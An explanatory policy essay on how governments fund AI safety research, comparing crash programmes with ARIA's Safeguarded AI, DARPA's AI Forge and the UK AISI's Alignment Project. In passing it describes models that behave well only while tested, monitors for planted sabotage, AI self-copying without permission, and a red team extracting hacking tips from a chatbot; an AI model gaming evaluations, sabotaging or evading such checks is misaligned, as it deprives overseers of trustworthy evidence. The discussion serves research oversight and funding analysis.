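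One of the two studies mainly concerns invention and new firms, and the other output and productivity, so they don't directly conflict. The programmes also differed. OSRD supported many fields with obvious civilian uses after the war, while NASA bought mainly from specialised industries for a single purpose. An AI safety programme could resemble either, depending on how widely it publishes and how many kinds of research it funds. But its main benefit would be fewer or smaller disasters, which neither study's methods would detect.

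Kantor and Whalley found that inventors in space industries moved towards places with the relevant skills. So a crash programme can attract specialists, but it takes them from other work. In AI safety, experienced people seem to be scarcer than money. If a new programme recruits mostly from other safety projects, it could add much less safety research than it funds.

### Why the method fails on some problems

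The economist Richard Nelson, in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), asked why a country that could put men on the Moon couldn't solve the problems of its poorest city districts. Part of his answer was political, since people disagree about what schools should achieve and who should pay for them. He also argued that know-how advances unevenly, and that money and good organisation can't make up for missing know-how. In later work he argued that know-how grows fastest where people can experiment away from the real setting, see clearly whether a change helped, and reproduce the result elsewhere. Engineers can do all this with a rocket engine on a test stand, but a teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next, often for reasons nobody can identify.

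The long campaign against cancer illustrates the difficulty. Kantor and Whalley note that President Nixon cited the splitting of the atom and the Moon landing when he asked for a national effort in 1971. President Obama began another, the Cancer Moonshot, in 2016, and President Biden renewed it in 2022. Treatment has improved considerably in that time, but cancer is many diseases, and there is no point at which an official could declare the mission complete.

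By Nelson's criteria, AI safety has an advantage over teaching because researchers can copy a model exactly, change one thing and run the experiment thousands of times. It also has a disadvantage, because a successful experiment on today's model may not apply to a more capable one, and researchers often can't clearly tell whether a change has made a model aligned or only made it look aligned.

Other critics object to missions in general. *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by the Swedish economists Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, argues that Apollo is a misleading model because it was a narrow engineering task, while most modern missions concern social problems with no agreed solution. The editors also argue that officials lack the information to choose well, that companies and other interest groups capture the money, and that governments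 ignore what the same people and funds would have achieved elsewhere.

Mazzucato would answer the information argument by pointing to her portfolio approach, in which officials don't have to know the solution in advance. Defenders can add that markets fail too, and that a collection of failed missions is no more representative than a collection of famous successes. From my reading of the record, I would favour neither side in general, because most of the disagreement is about which problems count as missions.

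The information argument is weaker than usual for AI safety because it depends on a market choosing better, and there is hardly a market for research that mainly protects other people. The other two objections are more serious. The few companies that build frontier models would be both the programme's main advisers and its likely beneficiaries, and nearly all the researchers it hired would have had other useful work to do.

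A smaller, more exploratory programme may suit problems that a crash programme doesn't. Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), give three conditions under which the DARPA model fits: the research serves a mission, the technology is at an early stage where progress is slow but could speed up, and the existing system for developing ideas works badly. Much alignment research seems to meet all three. But the model is meant for finding out what might work, and DARPA's success with it is not evidence that spending a hundred times as much would bring an answer sooner.

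### Testing the comparison

The four programmes shared several features that made them easier to run:

| Programme | Agreed end point | Evidence of success | Main customer | Who held the key inputs | Did the target move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | A test explosion | US military | Mostly the state | No |
| Apollo | A landing and safe return | Direct observation | NASA | Contractors, with state money | No |
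| Warp Speed | An authorised vaccine | Large clinical trials | US government | Drug companies | Somewhat, as the virus mutated |
| HACMS | Vehicles that resist remote attack | Proofs and Red Team attacks | US military | Universities and companies | Somewhat, as attackers adapt |

AI safety has no agreed end point of this kind. HACMS came closest to having the same problem, since "secure" is also vague. Its researchers dealt with this by proving a list of narrower properties. Safety researchers can do the same for some purposes, for example by requiring that an AI agent never gain access to a particular network. But alignment depends on what people intend, and their intentions are often vague or contradictory. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can write down concisely what correct behaviour means even for the core of an operating system.

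Success is also much harder to observe in AI safety. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, only eight of the first 170 to fall ill with Covid-19 had received the vaccine, so experts didn't have to guess whether it worked. An evaluation of alignment is less conclusive, because a model might behave well only while it is being tested. This undermines the strategy of backing many projects at once, because when the test is weak, funding more projects mostly produces more false successes. Suppose a programme funds ten alignment methods, only one of which works, and its test passes every working method but also 20% of those that don't work. On average, the test will pass the good method and 1.8 bad ones, so a method that passes has only about a 36% chance of working. If the test wrongly passed only 1% of bad methods, that chance would be about 92%.

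A safety programme also lacks a single customer. Writing about climate change in 2010, David Mowery, Nelson and Ben Martin argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo produced technology for one government buyer that cared little about cost, while clean energy has to appeal to millions of buyers. AI safety is somewhere in between. Only a few companies need to adopt a method for it to cover the most capable models, but they compete with one another and may reject anything that makes their products slower or worse. The experience of HACMS suggests that adoption can lag even when the customer is the government department that paid for the research.

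Frontier AI companies, rather than governments, own the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. Operation Warp Speed is therefore a better guide than the Manhattan Project, because it worked with companies that already had the technology. A government could likewise commit in advance to buy, say, a monitoring system that catches a given share of planted sabotage attempts. It couldn't write a similar contract for an aligned superhuman system, because neither side would know whether the company had delivered one.

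Finally, AI changes while the research is under way. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its safety programme when it dropped the competition, because frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Groves could trust that plutonium would behave the same way in 1945 as in 1944, but a five-year AI safety programme has to plan for models that nobody has built yet.

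### Which parts of safety research fit the model

Verified software is the best fit because a programme can state the properties it wants, check the proofs by computer and invite hackers to attack the result. Verification used to take a great deal of labour. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Writing the code took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the tools took another nine. These figures predate AI systems that can write proofs. ARIA, which cites HACMS as a precedent, hopes that AI will make verification faster and cheaper.

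The main limit is on what researchers can verify. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a system and its proof together. A large AI model is an extreme case of existing code, because training produces billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and there is no specification to compare them with. It therefore makes more sense to verify the software around the model, much as the HACMS researchers contained the camera program without trusting it. This approach is very close to control research. But the helicopter could fly without its camera, whereas an AI system is useful only if its answers and actions leave the partition. People could therefore still act on a model's bad advice even if a verified container stopped the model from breaking into other computers.

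Proofs also depend on their assumptions. When researchers stress-tested compilers in 2011, they found bugs even in CompCert, all in parts that the proof assumed were correct. HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct.

Secure hardware is therefore a natural next goal, and it suits a mission-style programme for many of the same reasons. Engineers can specify that a chip must resist tampering or never release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and attackers can test whether it meets those requirements by trying to break it. The state is a plausible first customer because it needs secure computers for its own secrets. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so the programme would have to start well before the hardware was needed.

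Test methods suit a mission-style programme better than they might seem to. Nobody can check a test against a model's true intentions, but researchers can plant a known fault in a model and measure how often the test finds it. DARPA did this with ordinary software in a programme that ran alongside HACMS. Some teams hid malicious functions in programs while others built tools to find them, and DARPA tracked the rates of false alarms and missed detections. An AI version would give officials a measure of progress and a reason to end projects that didn't improve it. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in training, so a good score would show only that a test catches the kinds of fault its designers thought of.

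The comparison with crash programmes is weakest for the problem of knowing whether a highly capable system is aligned, which has no agreed specification, no decisive test and no small-scale demonstration to build on. A government can still usefully fund work on this problem, but the early stages would look more like the decades of physics before the Manhattan Project than like the project itself. Until that work produces a test that experts trust, a deadline and a very large budget could do harm, because officials under pressure to announce success would have to rely on tests that a misaligned model might pass.

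## How do agencies modelled on DARPA run safety research?

Agencies modelled on DARPA put one official in charge of a research programme and let that person change it as the field changes. ARIA did so with Safeguarded AI, a British programme that uses mathematical proof to make AI safer to rely on. In 2025 its director cancelled an £18 million award shortly before applications closed, because AI was advancing too fast for the money to be well spent. DARPA's own programme, AI Forge, gives its manager less freedom. The White House chose its research areas. Companies and defence agencies helped write its list of problems, and a council selects the projects. ARIA's programme has adapted faster so far, but it has also moved away from making AI systems themselves safe.

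### From thesis to closure

A programme director begins by publishing a thesis that explains what the programme should make possible and how. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that ARIA wants any programme to aim at a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to appear without ARIA. The £18 million award eventually failed the last condition, which is a test of additionality.

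The director then divides the work into technical areas. In Safeguarded AI, some teams develop mathematical theory, others turn it into software, and others apply the software to practical problems. This lets the director cancel one area without ending the programme. But the areas depend on one another, so a delay in the theory can hold up the software.

ARIA publishes a call for proposals for each area. Its cybersecurity call of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes the selection process. Applicants for the main awards submit at most five pages. Staff check each proposal for scope, security risks and conflicts of interest. Experts inside and outside ARIA then review the proposals, but the programme director chooses and must justify the choice internally. ARIA expects good proposals to be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others, and it judges the portfolio as a whole. A proposal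 with middling reviews could therefore win because nobody else is trying the same approach.

After selection, the director and the team have about four weeks to agree on activities, milestones and a budget. ARIA won't negotiate its standard funding terms, which saves time. For the first cybersecurity projects, it planned to publish the call on 20 May, close applications on 1 July, notify the winners by 31 July and have research start on 1 September, about three and a half months after the call.

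Once work begins, the director can stop a project or change its target, and can redesign or cancel a whole technical area. The programme itself has an end date. Safeguarded AI started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, so anything it builds will then need another owner. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, because open-source software needs people to maintain and document it after the grants end.

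The main risk is that these programmes depend heavily on the director's judgement. Outside reviewers only advise, so a director with a mistaken theory of the field can spend three years and tens of millions of pounds on it.

### Proofs about what an AI system will do

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. According to Ammann's summary of Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies safety before allowing the AI to act.

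Suppose an AI system is going to control part of an electricity grid. Engineers first write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including what they don't know about demand and the weather. Then they write a specification of acceptable behaviour. Ammann's example of a specification is a limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing, which for the grid might be:

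P(blackout | AI controller) ≤ P(blackout | no intervention) + ε

Here ε is the extra risk people are willing to accept. The AI system produces a controller and a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A small program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper lets the controller run only if the check succeeds. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the certificate, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

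This is practical only if certificates are much easier to check than to find. Supermartingale certificates can meet this condition. Each is a function V that gives every state of the grid a non-negative number, which must be at least 1 in any blackout state. If V never rises on average from one moment to the next, the chance of ever reaching a blackout from a starting state s is at most V(s). For example, if V(s) is 0.001, the chance is at most one in a thousand. An AI system is well suited to finding such a function, which might take an enormous search for a complicated grid. The checker only has to confirm that the function has the required properties.

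The guarantee holds only for the modelled grid, so if the engineers left out a way that the grid can fail, the real grid may still fail that way even though the proof is correct. The specification also contains choices that can't be settled by mathematics, such as how large ε should be and who decides. ARIA therefore included a technical area for economists, lawyers and other social scientists, who study how the people affected could help to set acceptable risks.

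ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a £59 million budget for the programme and 22 theory projects. Most are at British universities, but the list also includes teams in Pisa and Tallinn and two independent researchers. ARIA asked them to produce a single shared document, about as long as a dissertation, defining the languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* later marked at least seven of the projects as closed. Some may have reached the end of their grants, so the number isn't evidence that ARIA is quick to stop weak projects.

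Other teams were to build the software and interfaces, and a third group was to test the results on problems such as balancing energy networks and running clinical trials. The programme would have trained its own AI systems in the machine-learning area. ARIA planned to give £18 million for this work, about 30% of the whole budget, to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It would first fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

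### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

By the time those proposals were nearly due, Dalrymple no longer thought the award was worth making. He told ARIA in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected when it came out. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had found the same pattern. He stressed that he was reacting to a trend across four or five models rather than one surprising release.

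The winner of the £18 million would have spent it on giving AI systems the skills the programme needed, such as working with formal models and proofs. Dalrymple now expected many of these skills to appear soon anyway, because frontier companies were improving their models quickly. He thought it more likely than not that he would complete the selection without choosing anyone.

It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could stop the competition so close to the deadline. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, who also agreed, and they ended the competition.

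A public agency cancelled nearly a third of a programme's planned spending after what seem to have been two conversations. The case also shows that the power to stop something isn't always enough. Dalrymple had that power, or could easily get it, and might still have finished a selection he expected to be pointless if a colleague hadn't asked the obvious question.

The decision looks sound on the available evidence. It depended on whether companies would develop these skills in time without ARIA's funding, which seemed unlikely when Dalrymple designed the award but likely by late 2025. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which ordinary language models had to write code with a proof that it met each specification. Without any training from ARIA, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% of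 those in Lean, a more general proof language. Meeting a specification that somebody else has written is easier than deciding what a power grid's specification should be, but it is roughly the kind of skill that the award would have funded.

The same argument could apply to the rest of the programme. If AI systems are improving so fast, they may soon build the tools as well. Dalrymple answers that better models make the tools more useful. A good proof checker becomes more valuable as models get better at finding proofs, whereas a trained model loses most of its value when a company releases a better one. This seems right for the checker and the specifications, but it is less convincing for ordinary software development, which AI agents can increasingly do cheaply.

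The cancellation also had drawbacks. Any teams that had taken up the first-phase funding had spent months on proposals that ARIA would never judge, and they may be less willing to apply again. ARIA also gave up on having the machine learning done by a non-profit that met its governance and security standards. The programme now relies on models from companies whose governance and security it does not control.

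### What replaced it

ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it to the tools. Dalrymple had focused mainly on AI that controls physical equipment, but he now wanted a toolkit that could also verify software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet. The idea builds on HACMS, and ARIA had chosen Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, as its next chief executive.

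By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director and published a new thesis. She argues that people's ability to check software is falling behind AI's ability to write it. Her example is a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If nobody can check work produced at that speed, organisations will either use software they shouldn't trust or miss out on software they could have trusted.

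The programme now has two technical areas, tools and applications. The theory teams are looking for a common language for systems as different as computer programs, power stations and neural networks. Ammann compares this ambition with the relational model of 1970, which underlies most modern databases. Other teams are designing a database for AI agents that stores a theorem only if it has been proved. Every stored theorem would then be true, provided that the proof checker has no bugs and its basic assumptions are right. Because a machine checks the proofs, most undetected mistakes would be in the specifications and assumptions, so the interface teams are working on ways to help people inspect those.

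Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Safeguarded AI began with an explicit plan to shape other countries' rules through its safety research, by demonstrating a safe way to deploy powerful AI and building a consensus around it. About two years later, ARIA had stopped counting on that plan. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what engineers and standards bodies think is achievable, but she expects this to happen slowly.

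The programme is now at the edge of AI safety research. The original plan was to make an AI system's own actions safe. Much of the new work would protect computers from attackers who use AI, which is valuable but would be worth doing even if every AI system were perfectly aligned. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research theme to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Some projects remain close to the original purpose, such as tools that help people oversee fleets of AI agents. Ammann acknowledges that the programme depends on alignment research done elsewhere, because AI agents are more useful the more aligned and reliable they are. She also leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

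### Eight weeks to build, attack and start again

The £20 million cybersecurity call is the clearest example of how ARIA now steers research. It offers three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software and prove that it is secure. One "Red Team", with a budget of £2–3 million, will attack everything they build. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams build and verify for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and the Blue Teams spend the last week studying the results and agreeing on a new target with ARIA.

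These short cycles address the same problem that ended the £18 million award. If nobody can predict what AI will be able to verify in a year, a team shouldn't commit to a target for that long. ARIA asks applicants for a manageable first target and harder ones to follow. A team might begin with the part of a remote-login server that handles messages from strangers, and later try to verify the whole server.

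The Red Team gives ARIA evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' own account of their success, and it may find attacks that a specification left out. But it will have only one week to attack three to five different systems, whereas the HACMS hackers had six weeks to attack a small drone. A failure to break in will therefore be weaker evidence than it was in HACMS, even though the Red Team can prepare by watching the Blue Teams at work and ARIA expects it to use AI heavily.

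ARIA's economic case for the call is less persuasive. It estimates that a robust solution to cyberattacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. This rests partly on a European estimate of the cost of cybercrime in 2020, which ARIA extends to 2025 with what it calls a "naive projection". On these figures, a £20 million call would be worth funding if it had a one in 50,000 chance of producing such a solution for a single year. Almost any cybersecurity project would pass that test, so the estimate can't help ARIA choose between them. Its list of what it won't fund is more useful, and includes projects with vague claims of assurance or no plausible route to deployment.

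By November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had not named the first winners of its call, although their work was due to begin on 1 September. The call was still open to Blue Teams. ARIA was reviewing applications every quarter, though it had originally planned to review late ones about once a month. Its quick timetable may have slipped, or the teams may have started without an announcement.

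### AI Forge starts from a government plan

AI Forge came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As DARPA quotes it, the plan called for "a technology development program led by DARPA", working with CAISI and the NSF, to advance interpretability, control and robustness. So the White House, rather than a program manager, chose the programme's three research areas.

DARPA worked out the details at the January 2026 workshop, where eight frontier AI companies and the defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the first list of challenges. It also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. Many of the challenges are central to AI safety. One is to find the cause when an AI system fails only after a long series of actions and nobody can look inside the model. Another is to develop tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in use, even if the agent can tell when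 it is being tested.

The list also reflects the needs of the people who wrote it. One challenge concerns models that keep learning after deployment, which an attacker could corrupt by feeding them misleading data. DARPA holds that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make them secure. A safety researcher might reasonably ask first whether armed forces should use them at all, but AI Forge isn't inviting proposals on that question.

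DARPA hopes the research will eventually lead companies to invest, because a successful university project could show that a neglected problem is less risky to work on than it looked. DARPA also tells companies that taking part will improve their standing in national security and help them shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. This gives companies a reason to contribute models and expertise, and some influence over the tests their own products may have to pass.

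### How a university wins an AI Forge award

In June 2026 DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities, and it received nearly 130 responses. The request, *AI Forge Program* (DARPA, 2026), allowed one response per university, authorised by a senior administrator. DARPA also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, what had prevented it. DARPA seems to have been as worried about slow contracting as about slow research. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by the AI Forge program manager, contrasts AI companies' rapid releases with rigid government procurement that takes years.

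According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the programme's website, an award takes the following steps:

1. Riverside Research, the programme's administrator, sends the call to universities that have joined the forum.
2. A university submits a five-page abstract that addresses one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
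4. The council selects the winners after the presentations.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Riverside Research handles the paperwork and contracts without choosing the projects. This separation should help a small government office run many awards at once, but it gives the program manager less personal control than is usual at DARPA. Marge presumably has considerable influence over the council, but he has to share the decision.

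The awards were smaller than DARPA had suggested. In June it spoke of projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round had a cap of $1.5 million, including salaries and university overheads. Teams separately request the cloud computing and model credits they need, with no fixed limit. This is a sensible way to support researchers who have good ideas but can't afford to run large models, though it makes the total value of an award hard to judge, because the computing could be worth very little or more than the cash.

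A university may submit only one abstract in each round, and if it sends several, only the first valid one counts. This keeps the number of proposals manageable, but a university with ten strong AI groups gets no more chances than a university with one, and its administrators have to choose between the groups. They may well prefer a famous professor to a risky idea, a bias the DARPA model is supposed to avoid. An unsuccessful team can try again when the next round opens, about six months later.

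Principal investigators and their co-leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can do much of the technical work, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. The rule is understandable for a security agency, but it could exclude some very good candidates, because many AI researchers at American universities came from abroad.

The rules on results are much more open than the rules on who can lead a project. AI Forge expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A researcher in France or China couldn't lead an AI Forge project but could use its results. If the programme produces a good test for AI agents, these licences would make it easier for other countries to adopt it.

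### Fewer challenges in the second round

The first round had closed by August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. At that time GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA doesn't seem to have named the first winners since, so it is too early to judge the programme by its research.

The agenda has already changed, however. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round instead of 15, and adds a fourth research area called AI assurance:

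| Research area | Challenges in the first round | Challenges in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
| Control | 5 | Enforce limits on agents; verify that they stay steerable; control AI that does research on its own |
| Robustness | 5 | Protect missions from adversaries that adapt; keep AI systems secure and available after an attack |
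| Assurance | None | Verify scientific results beyond human expertise; keep checking that a system deserves trust |

Assurance is partly a new label for work in the first list, which included verifying scientific results, under interpretability, and gathering evidence that a system is fit for a mission, under control. The greater emphasis on AI that does its own research looks like a real change. In the first round it appeared mainly as one use for secure testing environments, and now it has its own challenge. The new list has no separate challenge on corrupted training data, although researchers might still be able to address it under robustness.

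These changes show that DARPA is willing to revise the agenda as promised, but they could also make it harder to build up a line of research. A team that wins a 12-month award may find its problem has been dropped from the list before it finishes. University research often depends on doctoral students, who need several years, so some groups may choose topics they can already fund from other sources.

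### Speed, openness and who decides

ARIA's programme can change direction faster than AI Forge because fewer people have to agree. Three senior officials were enough to stop the £18 million award, and a Blue Team can get a new target every eight weeks. AI Forge changes mainly between rounds. But every AI Forge award ends after a year, which limits the money wasted on failed projects without anyone having to admit a mistake. ARIA's method works only if the director notices a failing project and is willing to act. However, AI Forge also stops funding projects that are going well, unless it finds a way to renew them.

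ARIA is more open than AI Forge about who can take part. Companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can all apply, although ARIA normally expects more than half of a project's work to take place in Britain. AI Forge may turn out to be slightly more open about results. ARIA's tools are open source by default, and its cybersecurity teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they can keep ownership of the software. If they haven't moved towards using or selling it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may make them release it or give the commercial rights to someone else. ARIA accepts some secrecy because it thinks companies will help get the software into use.

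The programmes are also prone to different mistakes. Safeguarded AI is built around one director's view that mathematical proof is a good way to make AI safe. AI Forge's list is a compromise between many organisations, so it is less likely to depend on a single bad idea. But workshop participants tend to agree on problems they already recognise, and the companies there had little reason to propose research that might show that their models were too dangerous to sell.

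Each programme leaves large gaps. Safeguarded AI can do little about problems that nobody can state formally, including the central question of whether a highly capable model is aligned. AI Forge can fund work on that question, but only for a year at a time and only if a university leads it. METR, whose measurements helped persuade ARIA to change course, can't lead an AI Forge project because it is a nonprofit rather than a university. An American nonprofit with a promising idea about alignment would therefore struggle to get money from either programme unless it found a university to lead the work or could show ARIA that the idea involved formal proofs and would benefit Britain.

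## How does a state institute combine its own research with a grant fund?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests AI models and does its own research. In 2025 it also opened a fund, the Alignment Project, to teams in any country, including nonprofits that suited neither ARIA nor AI Forge. Doing both jobs makes AISI a better funder, because people who work on the newest models can help choose and improve projects. But the fund also takes time from experts who are hard to hire. AISI funded 60 projects in the first round, then dropped its plan for a second round in 2026.

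### What AISI does with its staff and money

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to signal a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is a directorate of DSIT, the science and technology department.

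AISI has about 100 technical staff. Some test models, often by attacking them. Its "red team" recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star, and it tells companies what it finds so that they can fix the problems. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Other staff do longer-term research. AISI's *About* lists, among other topics, how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned and whether AI systems could copy themselves without permission.

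Grants are a small part of AISI's budget, which was £66 million for 2025/26. The Alignment Project began with a little over £15 million from all its backers. Even if AISI had paid all of that in a single year, it would have spent less than a quarter of its budget.

According to DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, AISI's budget was to stay almost flat until 2029/30, while ARIA's was to rise from £220 million to £400 million a year. AISI was still well funded by international standards. The Star reports that CAISI, the American counterpart, would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

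HM Treasury says the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Grants aren't on the list, although "research" could include them. If ministers spread the money evenly over the four years to 2029/30, AISI would have £90 million a year instead of £60 million.

The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for cyber defence, and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

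The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already begun the standards work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published 12 days before the Treasury's announcement, it offered to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements on them.

### From a short form to monthly payments

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, but did not make clear whether these were part of the £15 million. Other backers included Canada's AI safety institute, ARIA, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences.

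Applicants could pursue either of two broad aims in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: finding ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, or finding ways to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither aim has a defined endpoint, and researchers chose their own projects. In this respect, the Alignment Project is more like an ordinary themed grant scheme than a mission. AISI steers the work later, when its staff help to rewrite the proposals and decide whether a team has met its milestones.

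Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI ran background checks and judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.

AISI then gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping it turn the idea into a full proposal. Most grant funders limit their contact with applicants at this stage. A sponsor who knows the field can tell a mathematician, for example, that somebody has already tried the idea, or that it would be more useful if it worked on larger models. But someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win, so AISI had a panel independent of the sponsors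 assess the final versions. Each of the fund's backers could also score applications by its own criteria.

A successful team could receive between £50,000 and £1 million, along with computing credits and advice. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, projects would normally last a year but could run from six months to two years. Teams could not negotiate the institute's funding agreement and had to start work within two weeks of signing it.

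AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so it can withhold money from a project that stops delivering. But the team has to spend money before it receives any. A group with a one-year budget of £600,000 would need to find about £50,000 for the first month. A university can do this easily, but a new nonprofit may struggle, and AISI makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. When the project ends, the team submits a final report, and AISI checks whether the team achieved what it agreed to do.

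Seven outside experts advise the project. They include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group also includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University. The mix reflects AISI's hope of bringing people from other fields into alignment research.

### One application in 13 succeeded

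More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Because the exact number of applications was a little over 800, the first and last of these success rates are upper limits:

| Stage | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest to shortlist | 101 ÷ 800 | 12.6% |
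| Shortlist to grant | 60 ÷ 101 | 59.4% |
| Expression of interest to grant | 60 ÷ 800 | 7.5% |

AISI therefore rejected about 700 applications on the basis of a form with at most 1,200 words of argument, and only 41 after reading a full proposal. The timetable allowed one week for the first stage, so staff had to review about 160 applications every working day if AISI kept to it. A short form spares applicants work, since 800 full proposals would have wasted months of researchers' time. But it also makes reviewers likely to misjudge applications, especially those from newcomers with an unfamiliar idea and no publications on AI safety, who are among the people AISI most wants to attract. The 41 teams rejected after a full proposal could later serve as a comparison group for measuring what the grants achieved.

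The second stage seems to have taken longer than planned. AISI aimed to tell applicants its decision by 19 November 2025 but didn't announce the winners until 20 February 2026, although some may have heard earlier. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to Granted AI, which reposted the government's announcement. So AISI is more willing than ARIA to pay for research abroad. This makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment, because a good method would protect British users wherever its inventors lived.

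### Was £27 million awarded or only available?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the fund's £27 million in two ways. In February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and other new backers joined, AISI called it the total funding "available", and the government's announcement used similar words. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, later stated that AISI and its partners had "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

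The February description is probably right for the 60 grants announced then, because the new backers brought in £12 million of the total only when AISI named the winners, and AISI was still planning a second round, which would have needed money. The average grant doesn't show which description is right, since it would be well within the permitted range whether the 60 teams shared all £27 million (£450,000 each) or only the original £15 million (£250,000 each). AISI may have used the rest for more first-round grants after it gave up on a second round, which would explain "over 60", but the change of wording is weak evidence for this. It is safer to treat £27 million as the size of the fund.

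The fund combines British public money with outside contributions. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which creates a conflict of interest if the fund supports research into the dangers of OpenAI's models.

### Three of the 60 projects

AISI highlighted three projects to show the range of research it was funding. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible so that it won't pursue hidden goals. The components communicate in ordinary language, which should let people follow the reasoning, though this is useful only if that reasoning actually produces the answer. The system also records where its information came from and how much to trust it, to help it separate fact from opinion.

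Bengio is also one of the project's seven advisers and sits on AISI's advisory board. This doesn't mean he influenced the award, and LawZero would be a strong candidate in any competition for alignment grants. But AISI should publish how it handles such cases, because in a small field the best advisers will often have connections with the best applicants.

In the second project, economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT use mechanism design, which works out what rules would lead people with their own interests to behave well, and information design, which works out what information would do the same. Developers can also decide what an AI system remembers, which economists can't do with people. For example, a developer might erase a model's memory of earlier safety tests so that it can't learn to recognise them. The team wants to turn such ideas into general tools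 for developers and policymakers.

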